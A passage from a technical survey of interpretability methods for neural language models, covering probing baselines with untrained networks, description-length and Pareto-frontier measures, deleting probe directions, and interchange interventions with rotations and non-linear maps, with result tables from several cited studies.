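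so on average the layer preserves the distance between the words, and with many rows the actual distance is close to the average. Non-linearities distort these distances but seldom make two words identical. In transformers, the architecture behind BERT and most current language models, skip connections also carry each word's vector forward.

In Zhang and Bowman's experiments, a probe given only random word vectors, which had to memorise tags, tagged 90.2% of words correctly, about the same as the lookup rule. An untrained network's vectors also carry traces of the neighbouring words, so a probe's score on them is a much higher and more useful baseline than chance.

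Untrained networks differ in which parts are random. Proj0, the random network used as a baseline for ELMo, kept ELMo's trained word vectors, so the difference between the two reflects only what ELMo's later layers learned about context. If the word vectors are random too, the difference also includes what the model learned about individual words.

### Baselines in recent language-model studies

Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, used an untrained baseline to test whether small language models learn who did what to whom. They trained four models on Wikipedia text, the largest with 57 million non-embedding parameters. Each model received a question such as "Who took a walk?" and a sentence containing the answer. A linear probe picked the answer's first and last words, and its score was the F1 overlap between the span it picked and the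 correct answer.

| Parameters without embeddings | Untrained | Pre-trained and frozen | Fully fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 |
| 3.2 million | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 |
| 18.9 million | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 |
| 56.7 million | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 |

Networks without pre-training reached more than half of the frozen models' scores. This baseline matters especially here because the "frozen" models were not entirely frozen. Griffiths and Musolesi kept the word embeddings trainable, since the models had never seen the marker that separates question from sentence. In the largest model, this added over 20 million trainable weights to the linear probe. The untrained networks had the same trainable parts, so the gap of 12 to 19 points must come from the pre-trained weights, though part of it could arise because embeddings adapt more easily to a trained network. When the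 researchers probed individual layers without adapting the embeddings, using 500 examples, F1 was between 10% and 26%.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) used models with random weights as a control for a method that looks for meaningful features in a model's individual activations without training a probe. With chance at 0.50, the method scored 0.608 on an untrained Qwen 3.5-4B and 0.801 on the trained one. The untrained and trained scores were 0.603 and 0.763 for Gemma 3-4B, and 0.679 and 0.844 for Mistral 7B. The paper attributes the untrained scores to similarities between input embeddings that survive the random layers.

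One random network may be unusually good or bad, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes comparing the trained network with many. The title refers to a brain-imaging study that found apparent responses to photographs in a dead fish. If b of B random networks score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

p = (1 + b)/(B + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. The paper tested linear probes for sentiment on 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Probes on every layer of BERT clearly beat guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. When the probes predicted part-of-speech tags instead, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the random networks.

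The sentiment result doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. Each probe was trained on 900 sentences with 768 activations as input, so by Cover's count it could have fitted almost any labels. Unless strong regularisation prevented this, overfitting may have hidden a real difference. The paper cautions that the other layers may also contain part-of-speech information, much of which is already available from the embeddings.

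Other studies replace the untrained network with a baseline that tests a more specific explanation for the probe's accuracy. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a probe used a 70-billion-parameter model's activations to predict which prompts would derail that model's responses, with a peak balanced accuracy of 0.866. The same kind of probe scored 0.72 on activations from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model that had not produced those responses. This baseline captures properties of the prompt, such as ambiguity, that a competent model represents but a random network might miss. The paper acknowledges that the remaining 14 or 15 points may still reflect a more detailed representation of the prompt. The larger model's wider vectors also give the probe more weights, which may account for some of the difference.

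*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) compares a probe for moral distinctions, trained on hidden states, with a baseline classifier trained on the text's word frequencies. The probe must beat the baseline by at least 10 points at each training checkpoint. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes a similar control based on short character sequences.

The second study also has a "random-projection control", which multiplies each of the trained model's hidden states by a random matrix, reducing it to 64 numbers. Unlike an untrained network's hidden states, these numbers still contain much of what the model learned, so a high score is no evidence that the probe learned the task.

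### Description length

Zhang and Bowman exposed the gap by giving the probe less data, and Hewitt and Liang made their probes more selective by narrowing them. Both pairs had to choose how much to cut the data or narrow the probe. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed leaving the probe unrestricted and scoring it partly on the effort it needs.

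They measure this effort by imagining that Alice has a set of vectors with their labels, and Bob has only the vectors. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that gives the correct label probability p, an efficient code needs −log₂ p bits for that label, so labels that the probe predicts correctly and confidently take few bits. But Bob does not start with a trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to give him one.

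With the online code, Alice never sends the probe's weights. She and Bob agree on its architecture, random starting weights and training method, then proceed in blocks:

1. Alice sends the first t₁ labels without a probe, using log₂ K bits for each if there are K possible labels.
2. Both train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses that probe to encode the next block, and they repeat the last two steps until Bob has every label.

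The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to all the correct labels in the next block.

For example, suppose there are two representations of the same 800 words, each word a noun or a verb. In the first, nouns and verbs lie in separate regions. In the second, the probe has to learn many words one by one. The probabilities below are for each word's correct label.

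| Words sent | First: probability | Bits | Second: probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0.50 | 100 | 0.50 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.90 | 15 | 0.60 | 74 |
| 201–400 | 0.95 | 15 | 0.80 | 64 |
| 401–800 | 0.95 | 30 | 0.95 | 30 |
| Total | | 160 | | 268 |

By the last block, the probes do equally well, so the representations would score the same on an ordinary test. The second representation needs 108 more bits because its probe learned more slowly.

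The other method, the variational code, charges for the probe's weights directly. Alice and Bob agree on a prior distribution α over the weights, and training produces a second distribution β. The length is

KL(β ‖ α) − E_β[Σ log₂ p(correct label)]

The first term is the code length of the weights. It is small for weights that can stay close to the prior, so training tends to remove hidden units the probe doesn't need.

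### What the code lengths showed

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment on ELMo, using an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The control task again gave each word type a random tag. Code lengths are for the online code, in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real | Control | Code length: real | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
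| First | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate with random tags than with real ones, but the random tags took 1.7 times as many bits to encode. Random tags gave higher accuracy at eight of the ten probe sizes tested, but never a shorter code. The variational code also shrank the probes. On the first layer, 55 and 35 hidden units remained for the real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for the random tags.

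Voita and Titov conclude that code length makes it unnecessary to search for the right probe. That holds for ranking the two tasks, but less well for measuring the difference between them. On the first layer, across the ten settings, the real task took between 87 and 96 thousand bits and the control task took between 477 and 790 thousand.

A shorter code for real tags than for random ones is also weak evidence about what the model learned. Real tags are easier to learn anyway, and their code was shorter even with word vectors that ignore context.

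The comparison with an untrained network is more informative. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's word vectors and replaced the weights above them with random orthogonal matrices. The next table gives online code lengths, in thousands of bits, for the word vectors and the first layer above them. The last column gives the share of the trained layer's reduction in code length that the random layer achieved.

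| Task | Word vectors | Random layer | Trained layer | Share of saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 462 | 294 | 192 | 62% |
| Dependency labels | 175 | 106 | 74 | 68% |
| Phrase types | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 | 12% |
| Semantic roles | 381 | 365 | 212 | 9% |
| Coreference | 60 | 65 | 51 | None |

An untrained network, which mixes in the neighbouring words at random, gets most of the benefit of context for tags and dependency labels, but nearly all of the benefit for phrase types and semantic roles depends on training. Voita and Titov report that context helped the untrained network less than half as much as the trained one on every task, but they compare compression ratios, which make the difference look larger for tags and dependency labels.

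They also report that the online and variational codes agree, which is usually true. Coreference, which asks whether two expressions refer to the same thing, is an exception. On ELMo's second layer, the online code was shorter for the trained network (55 against 65), while the variational code was slightly shorter for the random one (54.3 against 56.8).

### Accuracy and complexity together

Pimentel and colleagues objected to combining accuracy and effort in one number. Instead, they trained many probes of different complexity on each representation and plotted accuracy against complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the Pareto-optimal probes form the representation's Pareto frontier.

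They measured complexity in three main ways. The first is the rank of a linear probe's weight matrix. The second is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values (the amounts by which it stretches each axis), which they add to the training loss as a penalty. The third, which applies to any probe, is how accurately the probe fits its training data after they shuffle the labels of individual words.

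The Pareto hypervolume is the area under a frontier, up to a fixed maximum complexity. Suppose complexity runs from 0 to 1, and the best accuracy is 60% between 0.2 and 0.5 and 80% between 0.5 and 1. The hypervolume is then 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.58. Pimentel and colleagues advise showing the curves as well, since a single number doesn't show how accuracy changes with complexity.

They first warn against choosing probes for simplicity alone, because vectors that encode only a word's identity, whether one-hot or random, would then almost always appear to contain more linguistic structure than BERT. A one-hot vector has a 1 in the position assigned to its word and 0 everywhere else, so even a very simple probe can identify the word. For part of speech in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, either one-hot or fastText vectors beat BERT at every level of the nuclear norm.

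The result for one-hot vectors may partly reflect how the experiment counted complexity. Pimentel and colleagues kept the other representations fixed but trained the one-hot representation along with the probe. Each word therefore had a trainable vector that could store its tag, but the penalty covered only the probe's own matrix. Fixed random vectors carry the same information as one-hot vectors, yet in English their hypervolume under the nuclear norm was 0.63, against 0.85 for one-hot vectors and 0.91 for BERT.

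### A harder task

Pimentel and colleagues also blamed the tasks, because a lookup table tagged 86% of English words correctly, which leaves little for context to add. They proposed full dependency parsing instead, where the probe must find every word's parent in the sentence. The table shows BERT's hypervolume minus fastText's on three tasks, with complexity measured using shuffled labels.

| Task | Basque | English | Finnish | Marathi | Turkish |
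|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Labels of given links | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Full parsing | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.04 |

On parsing, BERT does much better than word vectors in English, Finnish and Basque, slightly better in Turkish and slightly worse in Marathi. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes much more about syntax than word vectors do, and that the difference had been hard to see on easy tasks.

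Some of the gap may simply come from BERT's access to word order. Their parser compares pairs of word vectors and has no other access to the sentence. FastText gives "the" the same vector wherever it occurs, so a parser using fastText cannot distinguish the first "the" in a sentence from the second, or identify which words are adjacent. BERT's vectors include word position, and so would those of an untrained BERT. The experiment had no untrained BERT baseline, so it does not separate the effect of learned syntax from that of word order.

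### The answer depends on the measure

Different definitions of complexity can rank the same representations differently. For part of speech in Finnish, fastText scores higher than BERT under the nuclear norm, 0.90 to 0.86. Under rank, BERT scores higher, 0.80 to 0.78, and with shuffled labels they tie at 0.71. The nuclear norm also depends on the scale of the activations, as an L2 penalty does.

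Pimentel and colleagues raise the same objection to description length, because it depends on the prior. If Alice and Bob agreed on a prior concentrated around the weights of a good tagger, those weights would take almost no bits to send. The online code has no explicit prior over weights, but its length still depends on the architecture, the training method and the block sizes. Comparing two representations under the same settings removes only some of this arbitrariness, because a given prior may suit one representation better.

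A probe's capacity is distinct from its bias, which is the set of functions that training tends to find. Limiting rank reduces capacity, while a nuclear-norm penalty changes only the bias. A probe could therefore score as simple on a measure of one and complex on a measure of the other.

### Random labels or random representations?

Control tasks randomise the labels, while control functions and untrained networks replace or randomise the representation. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argue that the two approaches are equivalent. They rearrange the earlier formula for the cross-entropy of a probe that predicts labels T from a representation R:

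H_q(T | R) = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q)

A low value can mean that R contains a lot of information about T, or that the probe closely matches the true probabilities. They argue that this supports Hewitt and Liang's two explanations of a high score.

Now replace the labels with random ones, C, and subtract the real cross-entropy from the control's. Then do the same with a random representation, S, in place of R:

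- random labels: I(T; R) − I(C; R) + (KL_C − KL) + H(C) − H(T)
- random representation: I(T; R) − I(T; S) + (KL_S − KL)

KL without a subscript is the real probe's error, and the KL terms with subscripts are the control probes' errors. If the randomisation is perfect, C is independent of R and S is independent of T, so I(C; R) and I(T; S) are both zero. H(C) and H(T) do not depend on the probe. Both differences then estimate I(T; R), with errors of the same form. With the same hyperparameters, the real probe's error also cancels in a comparison of the two methods.

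The best-known controls do not meet this condition. In Hewitt and Liang's control task, the word's identity determines its random label, so I(C; R) is close to its maximum instead of zero. Control functions and untrained networks that preserve the word's identity likewise leave I(T; S) well above zero. If the condition holds, a random-label control only corrects for chance, like the held-out shuffles described earlier.

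Zhu and Rudzicz also compared the criteria on more than 10,000 probe settings, using multilingual BERT and part-of-speech tags. They report that selectivity and the gain over a random representation "highly agree", but the rank correlations were only 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They call these correlations high because they are similar to those between accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same control, which ranged from 0.06 to 0.18. All of these are close to zero, so the two criteria could easily lead a researcher to choose different probes. It is safer to run both controls, as *What are They Thinking?* (2026) does for probes on Llama, Gemma and Qwen models.

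## Interventions: does the model use what the probe reads?

A network can encode a property that its task doesn't require. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed this by varying the network's training task instead of the probe. It probed for tense and for whether a sentence's subject and object were singular or plural, both in models whose training task required the property and in models whose task didn't. When the models learned their word vectors from scratch, so they couldn't get grammatical information from earlier training, the probes did about equally well in both groups.

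The same study built synthetic datasets in which a property relates to the task in one of four ways: it is noise, it is unrelated to the right answer but correlated with something else in the data, it partly explains the answer, or it completely explains the answer. Using the property could help a model much only in the last two cases, but a probe could score highly in all four.

Establishing that a model uses a property requires an intervention, however limited the probe is. As the XOR example showed, any probe scores the same on two models with identical vectors at the probed layer, even if only one of them uses the property later.

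### Deleting one direction

The simplest intervention deletes the probe's direction from the vector while the model runs. Researchers often take a large fall in the model's accuracy as evidence that it needs the property, and little or no fall as evidence that it doesn't. Both inferences assume that the deletion removed the property.

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tested this assumption by training a new probe on the vectors after the deletion. The experiments used small networks with four layers of 128 activations. There were five architectures, including transformers, LSTMs and Mamba, which updates a running state instead of using attention. Each network learned one of three tasks:

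- parity: whether the number of 1s so far in a string of 0s and 1s is odd or even
- permutations: the combined result of a series of reorderings of three objects
- brackets: how many brackets are currently open

Four random seeds for each combination gave 60 networks. In 58 of them, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the old one's after one direction was deleted. The property also remained readable when Jiang deleted every direction that affected the probe's scores.

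Jiang explains this with a vector that stores a property y twice, as (y, y). If the probe reads only the first copy, deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read the second copy. The network's accuracy then depends on which copy its later layers read.

The example depends on the probe using only one copy. A probe trained with an L2 penalty would weight both copies equally, and deleting its direction would remove both. But a property can survive the deletion even without a separate copy. Suppose y is 1 or −1, one activation equals y + n, and another equals n, where n is noise of 0.25 or −0.25. A probe that subtracts the second activation from the first recovers y exactly. Deleting that direction leaves the sum of the two activations unchanged at y + 2n, which always has the same sign as y.

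Deleting a probe's direction removes every linear trace of a yes-or-no property only if the probe's weight vector is parallel to the difference between the average vectors of the two classes. Training a probe for accuracy does not guarantee this.

Jiang's tasks are a good check on the method because the probed property is the answer the network has to output, so the network must represent it somewhere. Yet on parity and permutations, deleting one direction removed at most 4.9% of the networks' accuracy above chance. The losses reported for parity in an appendix are much larger, 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, with no explanation for the difference. The result for the new probes does not depend on which figures are right.

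### Deleting directions until the probe fails

If deleting one direction is not enough, a researcher can repeat the nullspace projection described earlier until a new linear probe does no better than chance, then run the model with all of those directions deleted. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) called this amnesic probing and used it to measure how a model's behaviour changes when a property is removed.

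Deleting many directions can damage a network whatever they encode, so Jiang compared each deletion with deleting the same number of random directions. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the four seeds. A loss of 100% means the network fell to chance. For the new probe, chance is 50% on parity, about 17% on permutations and about 9% on brackets.

| Task | Network | Directions deleted | New probe's accuracy | Network's loss | Loss with random directions |
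|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Transformer | 96 | 65.6% | 94.5% | 0.1% |
| Parity | Mamba | 72 | 51.2% | 46.4% | 0.0% |
| Parity | LSTM | 100 | 85.9% | 96.5% | 0.0% |
| Permutations | Transformer | 96 | 19.4% | 96.8% | 3.9% |
| Permutations | Mamba | 97 | 22.2% | 97.4% | 1.0% |
| Brackets | Transformer | 100 | 31.4% | 93.2% | 58.6% |
| Brackets | Mamba | 100 | 44.6% | 69.9% | 30.7% |

On parity and permutations, deleting the probes' directions did far more damage than deleting random ones. On brackets, deleting 100 of the 128 dimensions did serious damage even when they were chosen at random, so deleting fewer gives a fairer comparison. Deleting 32 of the probes' directions cut the transformer's accuracy above chance by 83% and Mamba's by 56%, while deleting 32 random directions cut them by 4% and 3%.

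Jiang concludes that the networks depend on the representations that the probes read, and that single deletions had hidden this. The comparison with random directions supports the first part. But the networks' drops in accuracy need not come from missing information. On parity, the LSTM lost nearly all of its accuracy, although a new linear probe could still read parity 86% of the time. Parity remained in a form that the LSTM's fixed output weights could not read well. Jiang's objection to deleting a single direction therefore applies here as well.

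In 12 of the 15 combinations of task and architecture, at least one network reached the limit of 100 directions before new probes fell to chance. Removal was harder still in Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, two pre-trained language models that Jiang fine-tuned on parity and brackets. These models have 768 activations per layer, and deleting up to 256 directions brought the probes to chance in only 4 of 16 runs. On parity, the average losses were 71% and 89%, compared with 1% to 2% for random directions.

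Jiang treats the losses from incomplete removal as a lower bound on the losses from complete removal. Jiang claims only that the networks cannot do the task without the deleted directions, which is weaker than claiming that they need the property.

### Deleting too much

Successive deletion can also remove features that only correlate with the property, a criticism that Kumar and colleagues made in 2022. Suppose a model stores two features, z and c, in separate activations and uses only c. In the training data, z and c agree 90% of the time. A researcher trying to remove z first deletes its activation. The next probe can still predict z from c with 90% accuracy, so the method deletes c too. The model's accuracy then drops sharply, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the model used z.

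Comparing this with random deletions does not reveal the mistake, because deleting a few random directions from a wide layer would hardly affect c. Training the probes on data where z and c are independent would protect c, but only if the researcher knows about c and can separate it from z. Grammatical properties are hard to separate because number, word order and word choice are correlated in ordinary text.

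Jiang's tasks largely avoid this problem because the property is the answer itself. They therefore show that deletion can detect a property the network certainly uses, but not how often deletion gives a false alarm for a property the network ignores.

### What linear deletion leaves behind

Even when every new linear probe fails, the property may remain in a non-linear form. This may have happened in one of the Mamba networks trained on parity. After 23 deletions, a new linear probe scored 51.4%, close to chance, but the network still did the task as well as before.

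The deletions were in the network's last layer, which normally feeds only a normalisation and a linear output layer. The likely explanations are that the network recovered parity through the normalisation, which is non-linear, or that the new probe missed a weak linear signal that the output layer could still use.

Jiang also compared linear probes with 256-hidden-unit MLP probes on the original vectors. The table gives their accuracies at the layers where the property had become readable.

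| Task | Network | Linear | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Mamba | 99.79% | 99.96% |
| Parity | Transformer | 99.93% | 99.95% |
| Brackets | Mamba | 99.94% | 100.00% |
| Brackets | Transformer | 99.21% | 99.96% |

Jiang infers that the linear probes were not missing much non-linear structure. That holds for the probes' accuracy, but it does not show that linear deletion is enough to remove the property. The linear probes were already above 99%, so an MLP could improve on them by less than one point. The table would look the same if a network stored one copy of the property linearly and another non-linearly. Training the MLP on the vectors after the deletions would be a better test for a second copy.

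In an earlier layer of Mamba, the MLP probe beat the linear probe on brackets by 6 points. Jiang suggests that the network encodes bracket depth partly non-linearly at first and makes it linear later. The MLP probe may also have computed part of the depth itself, as in the earlier comparisons of linear and non-linear probes.

### The most readable layer is not the most sensitive one

In Jiang's fine-tuned language models, the layer with the most accurate probe was not the layer where deleting the probe's direction did the most damage. Researchers often choose a layer for an intervention by probe accuracy, which would have led them to the wrong layer here. On brackets, the probe for Pythia-160M was most accurate in the last layer, at 98.8%, but deleting its direction did the most damage four layers earlier, where the model lost 30 percentage points of accuracy. For Mamba-130M, the probe also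 peaked in the last layer, at 99.0%, but deleting its direction there lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points, while the same kind of deletion four layers earlier lowered it by 46.

The losses varied widely between seeds, with standard deviations of about 20 points at the peaks. They also come from single deletions, so they measure each layer's sensitivity to losing one direction, not where the model needs the property. But the mismatch also appeared in Pythia-410M, the largest model in which Jiang tested every layer.

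Interventions can also go wrong when researchers probe one vector and change another. This can happen because a Mamba layer returns its own output separately from the running total that it adds to, and because software for Pythia-type models returns the last layer's vector after a final normalisation. Jiang found that leaving the layer's own output out of Mamba's stored running total gave a vector that differed from the correct one by 31% of its length in the middle layers, and by over 90% at either end.

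### Swapping instead of deleting

Deleting a direction can produce vectors the network never encounters in normal use. An alternative is to copy values from a run on another real input. On a parity task, Jiang copied Mamba-130M's second-to-last-layer vector at one position from a run on one input into a run on another. This restored 97.5% of the difference between the two runs in the model's score for the first input's answer, so the vector contained nearly everything the model needed for its answer. But swapping a whole vector does not show which part of it matters.

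Distributed alignment search, the rotation method described earlier, swaps only the part of a layer's activations that is supposed to hold one variable of a hypothesised algorithm. A standard test is the hierarchical equality task, in which the network receives two pairs of items and must answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One possible algorithm checks whether the left pair matches, then whether the right pair does, and compares the results. To test whether a layer holds the result for the left pair, a researcher swaps k rotated coordinates from one input (the source) into a run on another (the base). Training adjusts the rotation to make the network answer as the algorithm would with the source's left pair and the base's right pair. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of new swaps for which the network's answer agrees with the algorithm's.

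A small example shows why the rotation is necessary. Let v be 1 if the left pair matches and −1 if it doesn't, and let u be the same for the right pair. Suppose the network stores v + u in one activation and v − u in another. In the base input, both pairs match, so the vector is (2, 0). In the source input, neither matches, so it is (−2, 0). The correct answer is "yes" for both inputs. But if the left result comes from the source and the right result from the base, the algorithm answers "no".

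Swapping the first activation turns the base's vector into the source's, and the network still outputs "yes". Swapping the second changes nothing. But after rotating the axes by 45 degrees, one coordinate depends only on v and the other only on u. Swapping the v coordinate and rotating back gives (0, −2), the vector the network produces when only the right pair matches. The network now outputs "no", as the algorithm predicts. Both inputs originally gave "yes", so the "no" cannot have been copied from the source.

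### Why a rotation, and what it leaves free

A rotation allows for variables that are spread across many activations, as v was in the example. It is easy to reverse exactly, so the network can continue from an ordinary vector after the swap. Using a rotation assumes that the network stores each variable in a linear subspace (a line, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent).

Only the choice of subspace matters. If P is the projection onto it, the whole procedure reduces to

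h′ = h_base + P(h_source − h_base)

In a layer with d activations, choosing a k-dimensional subspace involves k(d − k) free parameters. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* swapped half of the dimensions in its language-model experiments. For Pythia-410M, which has 1,024 activations per layer, that is 512 × 512 = 262,144 free parameters. A linear probe for a yes-or-no property has only 1,025, including the constant, so the rotation has about 256 times as many, even though both methods are linear.

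The researcher also chooses the algorithm, the layer and usually k, and the search is trained on the same outcomes it is supposed to test. We therefore have to ask what the map learned, just as we did with the probe.

### With no limit on the map, every algorithm fits

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) asks what happens if the map can be any invertible function instead of a rotation. It proves that for any network and any algorithm, a map with perfect IIA then exists, provided that five assumptions hold:

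- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts.
- No two inputs give the same vectors at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some vector that leads the later layers to give it.
- The network has enough layers and activations to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one activation to spare in each layer.
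- The network does the task correctly when nobody intervenes.

The proof builds a map that works like a lookup table. It gives every ordinary vector a new set of coordinates, each of which identifies the input on the list by itself. This is possible because a real number can have unlimited digits.

After a swap, some coordinates identify the source and the rest identify the base. Together they identify exactly which swap took place, and this determines the algorithm's answer. The map converts the coordinates back into an unused activation vector that makes the network give that answer. The third assumption guarantees that such vectors exist.

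In that case, the map computes the whole algorithm, and the network only turns the chosen vector into an answer. Intervention therefore has the same problem as probing with powerful probes, because the network's output really does change, but the map determines what it changes to.

The paper proves that, assuming exact arithmetic, transformers with random weights satisfy the second assumption with probability 1. Limited precision matters more for the proof's lookup table, because a 32-bit number cannot identify an unlimited number of inputs.

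The theorem also does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from data, or that it would work on new inputs. The researchers compare it to extreme overfitting. Whether the problem arises in practice therefore has to be tested by experiment.

### Perfect scores on random networks

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* first tested this on a small network with three layers of 16 activations, trained on the hierarchical equality task. It compared three kinds of map. The simplest swapped individual activations, the second used a rotation, and the third used a reversible neural network of up to ten layers. Each map was trained on 1.28 million swaps.

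With rotations, IIA for both equality algorithms fell substantially in the third layer. This would normally suggest that the network had already combined the two results by then. With the non-linear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so the drop that had seemed to locate the variables disappeared.

The non-linear maps also reached an IIA of over 80% on untrained networks with random weights. This figure is the best of five runs, and guessing would give about 50%. During training, simpler maps gradually reached high scores too.

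All three kinds of map failed on an algorithm that copied the first item unchanged and compared it with the others at the end. IIA stayed at about 50%, although the theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists. The non-linear map fitted over 99% of the training swaps when there were only 1,000, but no more than 55% when there were 1.28 million. The researchers conclude that the map was too small to fit the complicated function that the proof describes. A test that uses a non-linear map of limited size can therefore still reject some algorithms, much as a probe of limited capacity can fail to fit random labels.

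The second test used language models and a task called indirect object identification. A text introduces two people, for example Juana and Kristi, and then says that Kristi gave something to someone. The model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm chooses between the names using one variable, which records whether they appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. The researchers tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and swapped half of the dimensions in the middle layer.

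The two smallest models could not do the task even after full training. With non-linear maps, IIA was 100% for models of every size when their weights were random, but lower for the two smallest models after training. These two trained models therefore matched the algorithm less closely than random networks did.

The method works on networks that fail the task because IIA is measured on runs with a swap, where the map can steer the network to the right answer. The theorem assumes that the networks succeed at the task, but only in runs without a swap.

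### Training lets simpler maps succeed

The map's complexity is more informative when one follows a model through training. Pythia-410M began to learn the task around training step 3,000. A non-linear map with eight layers reached nearly perfect IIA at every step, including before training, so its score did not indicate what the model had learned. A four-layer map did almost as well, apart from a dip at step 1,000.

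Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only as training advanced. Rotations came close only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's own accuracy. The simpler maps' scores therefore depended on what the model had learned. This resembles the earlier finding that probes need less data or complexity on trained representations than on random ones.

If we describe a model by the simplest map that succeeds, the result depends on how we measure simplicity, as it also does with Pareto frontiers and description length. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* finds no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. Limiting the search to rotations assumes from the start that the encoding is linear, but a search without limits can fit anything. Based on its results, the paper leans towards the view that models encode variables linearly, but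 it acknowledges that it cannot justify this formally.

### Networks with a known algorithm

A fairer comparison of the maps needs networks whose algorithm is known. The researchers trained two such networks, each to store the variables of a chosen algorithm in its second layer. The task used three pairs of items, and the right answer was "yes" if the middle pair matched and at least one of the others did too.

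One algorithm, called And-Or, stores whether the middle pair matches and whether either outer pair does. The other, And-Or-And, stores whether the left and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and right pairs both match. The two give the same answers on ordinary inputs, so only an intervention can distinguish them. The table shows the approximate IIA in the second layer.

| Algorithm in the network | Algorithm tested | Rotation | Non-linear map |
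|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | And-Or-And | 100% | 100% |
| And-Or-And | And-Or | 75% | Almost 100% |
| And-Or | And-Or | 100% | 100% |
| And-Or | And-Or-And | 65% | 100% |

The rotation identified the right algorithm both times, while the non-linear map barely distinguished the two algorithms. This is the clearest evidence in the study for restricting the map. But the test favoured the rotation, because training forced each network to store the variables in separate groups of activations, which a rotation can easily find. If a network stored the variables non-linearly, a rotation might reject the right algorithm.

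The test data were balanced so that a network that ignored the swap would score 50%, but the rotation scored 65% to 75% even for the wrong algorithms. An IIA of 75%, without a rival algorithm's score for comparison, is therefore weak evidence that a network implements the hypothesized algorithm.

### Rotations can mislead too

Even when the map is limited to a rotation, the search can find a subspace that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed that a swap can change the output by activating a normally dormant parallel pathway.

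A simple case involves two of a network's activations. The first is 1 or −1 depending on some property, but the later layers don't use it. The second is 0 on every ordinary input, and the network normally gets its answer from other activations. If the second became positive, the later layers would change the answer to "yes", and if negative, to "no".

Suppose the base is (1, 0) and the source is (−1, 0). Swapping either activation alone has no effect, because nothing reads the first, and the second is 0 in both vectors. But if the search chooses the diagonal direction halfway between the two axes, the answer can change. The difference between source and base is (−2, 0), and its projection onto the diagonal is (−1, −1). Adding this to the base gives (0, −1), so the second activation becomes negative and the answer changes to "no".

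The swap thus carries information from an activation the network ignores into one it doesn't normally use. A linear probe would read the property accurately and IIA could be perfect, although neither activation affects the network's ordinary behaviour. The search may well choose such a direction, since it optimises only for the effect on the output. In this example, a researcher could detect the problem by checking whether the vector after the swap resembles any that the network produces by itself.

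*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* summarises two replies. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that these illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the swaps and are not a basic flaw of the method. They also argued, as did Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), that what counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality. If "cause" means that changing the subspace changes the output, the diagonal is a cause. But to explain how the network normally reaches its answers, a researcher has to show that the subspace plays a part when nobody intervenes.

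Rotations can also appear to learn the task. In the Pythia experiments, their IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, and earlier studies had found scores above chance on networks with random weights. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) therefore applied Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to searches for rotations, to measure how much a rotation can learn by itself.

### New names

The perfect scores on random language models came from new test sentences that used the same names as the training sentences. A repeat of the experiment on Pythia-410M used one set of names for training and another for testing. With random weights, even the complex non-linear maps failed to find an alignment. On the fully trained model, the non-linear map still reached 100%, and the rotation scored reasonably high.

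The map had probably learned which vectors make that particular random network produce each name in the map's training data, which doesn't help with a new name. A trained model treats names more uniformly, so once a map has learned to change the order of the names, the model can produce the right one.

Changing the names thus exposed the failure on a random network without restricting the map. The same weakness lets a probe memorise word types. The experiment covered one task and one size of model, and a map could still learn something that applies to all names but that the model does not use in its own computation.

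## Tests on new data: probes for truth and knowledge in language models

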